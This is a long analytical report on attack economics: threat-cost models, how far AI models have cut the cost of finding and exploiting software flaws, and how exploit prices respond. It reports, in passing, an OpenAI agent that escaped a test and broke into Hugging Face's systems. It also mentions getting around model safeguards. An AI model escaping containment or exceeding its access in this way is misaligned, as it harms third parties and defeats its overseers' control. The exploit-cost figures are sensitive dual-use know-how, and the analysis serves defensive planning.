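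### What an attack is worth

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) proposed "economic threat models", which estimate what attackers stand to gain as well as what they have to spend, because a thief who can afford an attack may still decide that it would not be profitable. Its main example is a serial thief, who uses one exploit for a widely installed product to rob one organisation after another.

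Let s be the chance that a theft succeeds and L the value of what the thief takes. The chance of conviction is c, and F is the fine, or the equivalent in money of some other punishment. Each theft then earns sL − cF on average. If each theft also has a chance d of exposing the exploit, after which the victims' suppliers fix the flaw, the exploit lasts for 1/d thefts on average. Its value to the thief is

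V = (sL − cF) / d.

Suppose thefts work 80% of the time and bring in $50,000, while the chance of conviction is 1% and the punishment is equivalent to losing $1 million. Each theft then earns $30,000 on average. If each theft has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit, the exploit lasts for 20 thefts on average and is worth $600,000. Software that costs $400,000 to break would therefore not protect a company with $50,000 to lose, because the thief could still make a profit by robbing other companies too.

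Doubling the chance of exposure to 10% would halve the exploit's value to $300,000, even if the thief's chances of conviction and of success stayed the same. Schechter and Smith concluded that organisations should share what they learn from attacks. A reputation for sharing also makes an organisation a less attractive target, because robbing it puts the thief's later income at risk.

A thief who expects the flaw to be fixed quickly may instead attack many organisations at once. In Schechter and Smith's model of this "parallel" theft, each extra victim adds to the loot but also increases the risk of losing everything. If each victim holds $20,000 and adds one percentage point of risk, the best plan is to attack 50 victims. The thief then has an even chance of keeping $1 million, or $500,000 on average.

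These calculations can help a defender choose a budget for its security requirement, since a rational thief would pay no more than V for an exploit. They work less well for other attackers. Competitors gain from damaging one particular rival, so they have less need to spread their costs over many victims, and may look for mistakes in how that rival has set up its systems. Terrorists also benefit from damage, and may believe they have less to lose if caught. For insiders, Schechter and Smith thought that simply comparing the loot with the cost of the attack would be enough, because an insider typically commits one crime against one organisation.

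Buldas and colleagues combined gains and punishments with an attack tree. In their example, the competitor gains $6 million if it steals the code and releases a product first, but turning the code into a product costs $1 million. They calculated that the competitor's expected profit from the robbery route, allowing for punishment, was $319,000. A $2 million security package that halves the robber's chance of getting the code would turn this into a loss of $896,000, so they recommended buying it.

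The calculation includes the competitor's cost of developing the product even when the robbery fails, but the competitor could wait until it had the code before spending the $1 million. With that change, the same figures give an expected profit of about $1.36 million without the package and $577,000 with it. The robbery would still be profitable, so the company would have spent $2 million without deterring it. An attack tree should therefore record the order of the steps if an attacker can stop after one fails.

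Several researchers have used such trees to calculate the "return on attack", the attacker's profit relative to the cost. Bistarelli, Fioravanti and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of complex security scenarios using defense trees and economic indexes*, added countermeasures to the tree to compare the attacker's return with the defender's return on security spending.

The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack* project aimed to supply the missing prices. It planned to start from publicly available exploit prices, estimate how an attacker's costs depend on its existing capabilities, and use the results in attack trees. Defenders could then spend on security until attacks stopped being profitable, although the project acknowledges that attackers who are not rational complicate this. One result was *Formalizing Attack Trees To Support Economic Analysis* (2022), which describes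 a formal way to model attacks from the attacker's point of view, with the cost of exploitation as an example. The method combines prices, so its results would still depend on how well listed prices match what attackers pay.

*Cost damage analysis of attack trees* starts from the budget instead, and looks for the most damage an attacker can do with a given sum. This suits a budget-defined adversary, who might have enough money to reach several goals, especially if the goals share steps. For instance, an attacker who has paid for the access and labour to copy the database might be able to delete the backups for very little more. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. If no two goals share a step, a faster method works up from the bottom of the tree.

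### Attackers who start with different resources

The three-route example assumes an attacker who has only money. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out, about a similar tree, that such costs assume the attacker hires other people for each task, and that a skilled attacker's costs could be very different. The table gives the cost of one attempt for attackers with different starting positions.

| Attacker | Route A | Route B | Route C | Cheapest |
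|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has only money | $650,000 | $260,000 | $300,000 | $260,000 |
| Already holds the exploit chain | $150,000 | $260,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Already employs the operators | $500,000 | $110,000 | $300,000 | $110,000 |
| Can't buy or develop the exploits | Unavailable | Unavailable | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Already has a loyal agent among the administrators | $650,000 | $260,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

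With $200,000 to spend, only the second, third and fifth attackers can get the database. Schneier pointed out that attackers also differ in what they are willing to do. Organised criminals may risk jail, while bored graduate students usually won't consider bribery or blackmail, so the defender has to look at different parts of the attack tree for each.

The main objection to pricing whole attacks is that some of these starting resources are not for sale to everyone. An intelligence service may have agents whom their colleagues have trusted for years, or access it prepared long before needing it. Its staff may face no risk of prosecution at home. It may also be able to send people to a building abroad, or may not care if the victim finds out who was responsible.

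One way to estimate the cost is to price each resource at what another attacker would have to spend to obtain it. Physical access may require hiring a local burglar, which Buldas and colleagues priced at $100,000. Preparation can be priced at the wages of the people who do it, so five people each paid $200,000 a year for three years would cost $3 million. Buldas and colleagues predicted that, except for terrorism, "every attack will eventually have its true price", because people increasingly trade in attacks.

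i-Soon provides some support for this reply. It worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's police and state security ministry, and sold them hacking software and training as well as stolen data. A bureau without skilled hackers could therefore buy the results of their work, and an analyst could use i-Soon's fee as the price of the skills the bureau lacked.

The reply is weaker for legal immunity. Schechter and Smith's formula can estimate what immunity is worth to an attacker. In the example above, the thief expects to lose $10,000 per theft to punishment, or $200,000 over the life of the exploit, and would pay up to that much to be safe from prosecution. But a government might not grant immunity for that sum, or for any other. A criminal group might move to a country that tolerates its attacks on foreigners, but it would then depend on that government's goodwill and might lose its protection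 by attacking the wrong target.

Money may not be able to shorten the preparation. An attacker who needs a database this year cannot plant an administrator whom the company has already trusted for ten years. It can try to bribe an existing one, but that is a different route with a different chance of success. The $3 million price for three years of preparation applies only to an attacker who can wait three years. If a security requirement covers attacks that take up to one year, a newcomer cannot use this route at any price, but a service that started early enough can use it for almost nothing.

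A bribe may fail however large it is. Buldas and colleagues assumed that $1 million would persuade about one person in ten. If three administrators can copy the database and each decides independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A larger offer might persuade more people, but anyone who refuses can warn the company.

Tolerance of exposure is even harder to price, because it depends on what an attacker is willing to risk. If a cautious attacker spends more on stealth, an analyst can count that spending as the cost of its caution. But if the only workable route is certain to reveal who carried out the attack, a cautious attacker will not take it, even with the same budget as a reckless attacker who could.

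## How much has AI cut the cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities?

AI models can now find some serious flaws for a few dollars in usage fees, and can turn some publicly known flaws into working exploits for about $2,000. Both jobs used to take skilled people days or weeks. There is much less evidence on how much AI saves on the hardest work, which is building a reliable exploit chain against a well-defended product. Published costs range from $1.22 to $20,000, partly because they measure different things.

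### Counting the failed runs

The average cost of finding a flaw is

(M + H) / n,

where M is the spending on all runs, including those that found nothing, H is the cost of people checking the results, and n is the number of confirmed flaws.

Estimates of the cost of finding a flaw can be far too low if they leave out failed runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,000 runs in which Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that later broke HAWK, searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Someone who wanted a flaw that serious would have had to pay for the whole search, which cost up to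 $20,000, or about 400 times as much.

The search also turned up several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost up to $500 in model usage. Suppose an engineer earning $100 an hour then spent four hours checking each one and confirmed 30 as real flaws. Checking would add $16,000, for a total of up to $36,000, or $1,200 per confirmed flaw.

H is often smaller for attackers than for defenders. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, points out in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to assess every finding and fix each flaw correctly. An attacker can also test an exploit by running it. Some checks take little effort for either side, because standard tools detect memory errors automatically. When Anthropic used such tools to check 112 apparent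 flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, all 112 were real.

### Searches for unknown flaws

Failed runs accounted for most of the cost of an earlier search of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated blockchain. The average run cost $1.22. Only two contracts yielded a profitable exploit, so the search cost $1,738 per exploit. The exploits would have earned an average of $1,847, a profit of $109 each before any labor costs for setting up the search.

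With only two successes, the long-run average cost per vulnerable contract could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. An attacker could lower the cost by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw, but the researchers had already narrowed a list of more than nine million to actively traded contracts with public code and at least $1,000 to steal.

In May 2026, TrendAI's researchers found flaws far more cheaply in WordPress plugins, the add-ons that website owners install. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, their AI system found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours, at an average cost of about $20 each. The researchers also checked every finding by hand. If each check took 30 to 60 minutes at $100 an hour, it would add $50 to $100 per flaw, so human labor would make up most of the cost.

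### What $152 bought

The best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA reports that they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, plus 18 real flaws already in the code.

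Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported this as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the average was taken over four kinds of success: proving that a flaw exists, patching it, assessing a bug report, and linking these results. One flaw could therefore count several times for each team.

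The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models. At $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes. This is more than seven teams could have achieved by doing every job once for every flaw, so the count probably includes repeats. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that one system generated over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

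Dividing the same total by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 each. That may overstate what one attacker would pay, because several teams often paid to find the same flaw, and the total includes the cost of writing patches. The total leaves out the two years that teams spent building their systems, but a later attacker would not have to repeat that work, since DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source.

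Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, reported a different measure, $181 per competition point. A patch could earn six points and a proof two, so the figure reflects how well a team scored in the contest. The firm's system also stopped after the third of seven phases, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a longer search.

Much of the work in the contest did not need AI. Models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, less than a quarter. Zhang, Park and colleagues later tested an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software many altered inputs to trigger failures. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in 8,906 processor-hours. At an assumed five cents per hour, that would cost about $450, or $13 per flaw.

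The researchers had aimed the fuzzer at the right parts of each program, which the contestants had to find themselves. Still, the comparison suggests that AI saved little on the easier flaws. AI probably made more difference in programs written in Java. The fuzzer found only four of 23 flaws in those programs, while the contestants did about as well in Java as in C, the other language in the contest.

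After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. The teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full amount, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. The prizes also rewarded work with the people who maintain the software, so that figure covers much more than the cost of finding a flaw.

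The table compares the four searches, leaving out the cost of human checking.

| Search | Date | Total spending | Flaws found | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | August 2025 | $359,000 | 72 | About $5,000 |
| Smart contracts | October 2025 | $3,476 | 2 | $1,738 |
| OpenBSD | April 2026 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | Under $500 if there were 40 |
| WordPress plugins | May 2026 | About $6,000 | Over 300 | About $20 |

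The average cost falls about 250-fold in nine months, but most of the drop could come from the change of target. Plugin code varies widely in quality, while OpenBSD's developers have spent decades looking for flaws. Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that the $20 figure does not mean anyone can find a flaw in any WordPress site for that amount. A test has to keep the target the same to isolate the effect of better models.

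### One flaw, tested repeatedly

*The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint tested seven publicly available models on the flaw, a zero-day that was not in their training data. The best of the early models ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to eight months before the latest test in another.

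The cost of a successful run thus fell tenfold between July and September. The earlier improvement can't be expressed as a ratio, because the early model failed at $350 and it is not known at what higher cost, if any, it would have succeeded.

The $4.24 is the cost of a successful run and excludes failed ones. If the September model finds the flaw in only one run out of five, finding it costs $21 on average. Like BountyBench, the test used only code with a known flaw, so the $4.24 is more comparable to the $50 for the successful OpenBSD run than to the $20,000 for the whole search.

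### From a flaw to a working exploit

The flaw in OpenBSD can crash a machine, but it does not give an attacker control of it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a search that cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues thought that flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A flaw that is cheap to find may therefore be of very little use to an attacker.

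Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) priced the two stages separately in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They tested Mythos Preview on 21 recently fixed flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, they gave the model the versions of the program from before and after the fix to compare, and allowed it three attempts.

| Result | Flaws, out of 21 | Total model cost | Average cost |
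|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw and crashed Windows | 18 | About $2,200 | $122 |
| Gave an ordinary user full control | 8 | $15,700 | $1,963 |

A full exploit cost 16 times as much as a crash. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic sells to the public, triggered 15 of the 21 flaws but built no full exploit. It is unclear whether paying for more attempts would have produced one.

For a rough comparison with human work, the median exploit in Ablon and Bogart's data took 22 days to build once someone had found the flaw. At $1,000 a day, the work would cost $22,000, about 11 times the average for the Windows exploits. But Ablon and Bogart's exploits were for many products, and most of the people who built them had no fix to study, so AI's saving on comparable work could be larger or smaller.

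Buying an exploit could already cost less than building one with AI. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found sellers asking $500 to $10,000 for exploits that use publicly known flaws to escalate privileges on Windows. AI makes more difference when nobody is selling an exploit for the flaw an attacker wants to use, or when the attacker wants one within hours of the fix's release. Even Windows Autopatch, which distributes fixes relatively quickly, typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices.

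Working on the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If each attempt cost the same with both models, the cost per exploit fell by a factor of about 90. But the test omitted the sandbox that would normally confine such an attack, so these exploits would not have given an attacker control of a user's computer.

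Carlini and colleagues also describe two exploits for known flaws in Linux, one costing under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. They chose these two as the best demonstrations from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per success could be almost double the average cost per attempt.

There is less evidence on the cost of finding and exploiting zero-days. Mythos Preview took several hours to find and exploit a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, with no help after the first instruction. The exploit gave full control of a server from anywhere on the internet. But the usual protections happened not to apply to that part of the code, and the researchers gave no separate cost for this work.

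These costs also apply only to an attacker who can use the model. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and in the Windows tests it turned off the safeguards on its public models. An attacker may have to get around such safeguards or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

Open-weight models have caught up faster at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda compares GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, with leading American models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building, it scored 54.4, while the leading American models scored in the mid-seventies. Its predecessor had scored 24.4 on that test, so the gap was closing quickly.

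### Chains against hardened products

The Windows average of $2,000 per exploit is a misleading guide to the cost of a Chrome attack. An attack that might need three exploits would cost $6,000 at that rate, while Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain through desktop Chrome. The Windows exploits were for known flaws, and the model could study the fixes. A Chrome chain for sale needs several flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the exploits have to work together on the same version.

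ExploitBench, created at Carnegie Mellon University and the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, measures one part of this work. It contains 41 fixed flaws in V8, and each model is given the fix. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could at least reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview went on to run its own code in the V8 process for 21 of them, while no other model did so for any flaw in the standard setup. In a browser, that is like taking over one tab, so an attacker would still have to break out into the rest of the computer.

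A larger test, ExploitGym, covered 898 already patched flaws in V8, Linux and other software. With several security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview still failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws.

It did build some complete chains. In one case, researchers worked with it to extend a browser exploit so that just visiting a web page gave the attacker control of the operating system's kernel. But it failed to exploit a flaw in software that separates customers' machines in the cloud. It also found many Linux flaws that could be triggered remotely, but could not turn any of them into a remote exploit after several thousand scans. At the OpenBSD average of $20 per run, 3,000 such scans would cost $60,000. An average cost per successful exploit cannot include this result, because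 none of the scans led to a remote exploit.

By October 2026, a publicly available model could help build a full exploit chain for Chrome. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, took six days to build a chain of three flaws that ran code on Windows. Google has fixed all three. The $250,000 in the title appears to be a valuation of the chain, since six days' wages at $1,000 a day would be only $6,000 per person. Model usage and any earlier work on XBOW's tools would add to that.

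One success in six days does not show that XBOW could produce a chain every week, or that its chain would work every time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one try before the target notices. Some evidence suggests that AI can also improve reliability. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas publicly known exploits for it depended on chance.

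The cost of a long attack depends heavily on reliability. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a test on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and about 20 hours of expert work. According to lucavauda, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack one time in ten, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

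Suppose an agent has a 93% chance of completing each of the 32 steps in an attack. It finishes the attack about 10% of the time, so if an attempt costs $100, a success costs about $1,000 on average. If the chance per step rises to 98%, it finishes 52% of the time and a success costs about $190. This large effect of a modest improvement at each step may be one reason a task can go from apparently impossible to cheap within a few months, as happened with Xint's flaw.

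Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. lucavauda describes an incident that month in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions led nowhere, but it learned from some of them, and information from one break-in route helped it find the next. Extra attempts can therefore help an attacker more than independent ones would.

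An attacker may not need the kind of exploit chain that brokers sell. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), who work for the AI security company Hacktron, describe how they reached OpenAI's internal code in July by combining a software flaw with a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system.

### Whether the savings apply elsewhere

Many of these tests showed the model where to look. In 32 of the 48 scored projects in the AI Cyber Challenge, teams had to examine a recent change instead of the whole program. The Windows and ExploitBench tests supplied the fixes. Tests with such hints are realistic for an attacker exploiting a newly patched flaw, but they leave out most of the cost of finding a zero-day.

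A model may also have read about a flaw during training. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on known Linux flaws, the model referred to published exploit walkthroughs in a few cases. Tests can avoid this by using new flaws, as DARPA did, or flaws disclosed after the training data ends, as in the Windows test. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found little sign that memory inflated their results. AI models exploited 51% of all 405 previously attacked contracts in their set, and 56% of the 34 attacked after the models' training data ended.

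Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI models (Anthropic) or security products or services (TrendAI, Xint, XBOW and Trail of Bits). A low attack cost can help them persuade customers that they need better defences. Outsiders can often confirm a flaw, as Google did by fixing the three that XBOW found, but they can rarely check how many failed runs came before it or how much staff time it took.

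Commercial interests may also affect how companies interpret the trend. Xint argues that AI has made finding flaws nearly a commodity, which increases the need for a product that confirms and fixes them. AISLE builds an AI system that finds flaws, and its paper *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that discovery is not becoming a commodity, because the best models still fail to find many flaws despite serious effort and large searches remain expensive. Each claim could be true of different flaws, since results vary so much between WordPress plugins and the Linux kernel.

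Estimates of the rate of decline differ even more. CERT-EU says that each new generation of models has made equivalent analysis roughly ten times cheaper. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much text Claude models processed to produce a successful smart-contract exploit, and found that the amount fell by an average of 22% per generation. Four such reductions would cut costs by a factor of 10,000 at the first rate and by a factor of less than three at the second. The second rate misses part of the saving because it covers only successful attempts and ignores changes in the price of model usage. Neither rate reliably predicts the cost of attacking a particular product.

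Results from the end of 2026 show that AI is still finding serious flaws in heavily examined software, but they provide little new evidence about cost. In November, for example, Xint disclosed five critical flaws in nginx, a widely used web server, including one that lets an attacker run commands without logging in. That month it also reported a "blind spot" in how AI models look for flaws, which it had found while working on WordPress's core software.

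The cost of the next flaw also depends on what defenders have already fixed. Xint's *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, a webinar from September 2026, recommends measuring the cost of each additional flaw as well as the average. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and a new model can find 60 of them for $20 each but misses the other 40. An attacker with the model can find a flaw for $20. If the program's maker spends $1,200 to find the same 60 and then fixes them, the attacker has to find one of the remaining 40, which may cost as much as it did before the model existed. The model has then made it much cheaper to attack users who haven't installed the fixes, and possibly more expensive to attack everyone else.

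## Have exploit prices fallen as AI finds more vulnerabilities?

AI has made serious flaws much cheaper to find, but no public data show that exploits have become cheaper to buy. The offers on the newest broker lists are the same as in 2024, and asking prices on criminal forums are too unreliable to show a trend. However, prices can fall without the lists changing, and AI pushes prices both up and down.

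### Why cheaper flaws need not mean cheaper exploits

The cost of building an exploit sets a floor under its price, because sellers who can't recover that cost eventually stop selling. The ceiling is what the exploit is worth to the buyer. A lone seller can charge close to the ceiling, while competition pushes the price towards the floor. AI lowers the floor by making flaws cheaper to find. It can also lower the ceiling, because the product's maker can use the same models to find and fix the flaw, and an exploit is worth less if it may soon stop working.

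The most a buyer will pay is roughly the exploit's value per month times the number of months it should last. If the buyer has the same chance h of losing the exploit every month, it lasts 1/h months on average, so

maximum price = v / h,

where v is the value per month. Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to an agency. With a 10% monthly chance of losing it, the exploit lasts ten months on average and is worth up to $1 million. With a 50% chance, it lasts two months and is worth up to $200,000.

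The price of an exploit has then fallen by 80%, but the agency may be no better off. It needs an average of 1.2 exploits to keep its access for a year in the first case and six in the second. At the maximum price, a year of access costs $1.2 million in both cases, which is what it is worth to the agency.

If sellers compete, the price of an exploit is closer to the cost of building it. The table shows what a year of access would then cost if each exploit cost $300,000 to build, and what it would cost if AI cut that to $60,000.

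| Monthly chance of losing the exploit | Average life | Most the agency will pay for one | Exploits needed per year | Year of access at $300,000 each | Year of access at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | $1 million | 1.2 | $360,000 | $72,000 |
| 50% | 2 months | $200,000 | 6 | $1.8 million | $360,000 |

Access gets cheaper only if AI cuts the cost of building exploits by a larger factor than it shortens their lives. If exploits become five times cheaper to build but last a fifth as long, a year of access still costs $360,000. If their lives shorten but building them gets no cheaper, the agency stops buying, because nobody can build an exploit for the $200,000 it is willing to pay.

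This reasoning applies to buyers who want continuous access. An attacker who needs to break in only once doesn't care whether the exploit still works next month, so a lower price does save that attacker money.

Longer chains also tend to break sooner. If each flaw has a 10% chance of being fixed each month, independently of the others, a chain of three has a 27% chance each month of losing at least one and lasts 3.7 months on average. A chain of five lasts 2.4 months. Ellis reports that chains against the best-defended products now need five or more components, up from three five years ago. Better defences therefore require sellers to build more components, and a fix to any one of them can break the chain.

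A seller can often replace only the broken link in an exploit chain, but someone has to pay for that work. Ellis draws heavily on talks and interviews by Mark Dowd, an exploit researcher whose former company sold to Western governments. Dowd thinks outsiders badly underestimate upkeep, because every update to the product may break an exploit. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year on top of the purchase price.

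### How long exploits used to last

The usual baseline for how long zero-days last comes from Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for RAND. The zero-days in their data lasted 6.9 years on average after the private group found them, and outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of them per year. In the simple model, that average life means a 1.2% chance of loss each month. An exploit worth $100,000 a month would then be worth up to $8.3 million, although the agency would need to keep adapting it to new versions of the product.

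Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% a year from public records of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, according to Ellis. At RAND's rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of going five years without a second finder, compared with 51% at the higher rate. RAND studied flaws from a private stockpile, while the other study used publicly recorded flaws, which may be easier to find.

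If a second attacker discovers the vulnerability behind an exploit, both attackers may keep using it, although neither has it exclusively any more. But an exploit stops working once the software's maker finds the vulnerability and users install the fix. In 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that, by Google's assessment, attackers were already preparing to use, so their exploit may have become useless before they could attack anyone with it.

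Software makers are now fixing flaws in very large batches. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, and that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Nobody knows how many exploitable flaws remain. But if a campaign like this removed one in five at random, a stockpiled exploit that used a single flaw would have an 80% chance of surviving, and one that needed three flaws would have a 51% chance.

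Ellis argues that RAND's figure of 6.9 years "almost certainly overstates" how long exploits last in 2026, and that 12.7% should now count as the minimum rate of rediscovery. That is plausible, but some of the support is weak. Ellis cites an AI system that reproduced 51% of recently published flaws for $2.77 each, but reproducing a flaw from its public description is far easier than finding an unknown one. Ellis also concedes that no reliable public estimate of rediscovery exists for the expensive exploit chains that governments buy.

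### What changed in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, has the best data on the past year. Google sells both AI models and security services, but its figures don't show a surge in zero-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11.

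Even that small rise depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be a little over nine. One month is too little data to tell whether a surge began in August or the month was unusual.

Most of the growth came from n-days, which attackers began exploiting soon after disclosure. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on the analysis, that Google attributes the growth to rapid attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched software than to search for new flaws. This fits the evidence on costs, since AI has built exploits far more reliably when it could study the fix.

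Flaws found by AI can become n-days once they are disclosed. Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. All six learned of the flaw from the disclosure, so they did not have to find it themselves.

Fast, cheap n-day exploits should reduce what some attackers will pay for zero-days. If a target takes a month to install fixes, an attacker can wait for the next serious disclosure instead of buying a zero-day. The attacker would then pay no more for the zero-day than the n-day approach would cost, however long the zero-day would keep working. Waiting for a disclosure isn't an option against a target that installs fixes within hours.

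Google's figures show much less about how long zero-days last, because Google can count one only after somebody catches attackers using it. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that every zero-day in the data already had a patch, so exploits that nobody had caught were missing. A rise in the count could mean that defenders are catching zero-days sooner, which would shorten their lives, or only that attackers are using more of them.

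The doubling in disclosures is also a poor measure of the risk that any one exploit will stop working. Many of the new disclosures were for products from a few makers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, and fixes to Totolink's software don't affect an exploit chain for the iPhone.

### Do AI users all find the same flaws?

*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) makes the strongest claim that exploits have become short-lived. A "half-day" is a zero-day that buyers should expect to lose soon because people are searching for flaws in the same product so heavily with advanced AI models. The product's maker doesn't yet know about the flaw, so the exploit works as well as any other zero-day while it lasts. In the model above, v stays the same and h rises.

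d'Antoine expects this to affect the most valuable targets first. Many of the best offensive researchers now work for AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the products they know best are the popular ones that governments most want to break into. Models trained with their help should be especially good at finding flaws in those products.

The way an exploit is found creates a further risk. d'Antoine asks what happens if a researcher finds an exploit with a tool that belongs to a hostile third party, or if the search itself makes the exploit useless. Two exploits with the same specification could therefore last for very different lengths of time, and a buyer may be unable to tell which will last longer. If half of the exploits on sale will last ten months and half only two, the agency in the example would pay up to $600,000 for either kind. The owner of a ten-month exploit, worth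 $1 million, would have reason to withhold it or to offer a warranty like the one under which Toropov replaced Hacking Team's Flash exploit.

d'Antoine also thinks the market could quickly become both oversupplied and undersupplied. For example, a new model might help ten sellers find similar browser exploits in the same month, pushing down the price. One update could then remove all ten, leaving buyers with nothing.

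The essay's main evidence for these claims is the surge in published flaws, which d'Antoine acknowledges is an imperfect guide to useful exploits. D'Antoine is chief executive of Margin Research, an offensive security company. The essay concludes that government customers need to work more closely with industry and that researchers' skills will become more important, both of which would benefit such a company.

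AISLE agrees that easy flaws have almost no value. If everyone puts the same question to the same few public models, they all find the same flaws, so a finding from a single prompt is exclusive for almost no time. But AISLE says that different AI systems searching the same code produce findings that "barely overlap". It reports, for instance, that it found six flaws in curl, a data transfer tool, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. If this is generally true, a hard-to-find flaw could stay secret for years while AI uncovers thousands of others.

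The disagreement is about a measurable quantity. Suppose two AI systems each find 100 flaws in a program. If 50 of the flaws are the same, each system found half of what the other did, which suggests that each has about a 50% chance of finding any particular flaw. If only five are the same, the chance is about 5%. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both systems are more likely to find the easy ones, so a stockpile of hard ones is safer than the average suggests. An exploit's owner could use the result to estimate the risk that each new search by the software's maker will find the flaw it uses.

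AISLE sells an AI system that looks for flaws. Its business depends on that system finding flaws that public models would miss, because customers otherwise have less reason to pay for it.

### Which part of the work is scarce?

AISLE also argues that if vulnerability discovery were becoming a commodity, new supply would have pushed prices down. It says the top offer instead rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million today.

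The conclusion doesn't follow, because buyers at the top of the market are paying for much more than discovery. Ellis concludes from the same rise that the cost of turning flaws into a working chain is rising faster than the cost of discovery is falling. If so, the price of a chain could still rise even if discovery became a commodity.

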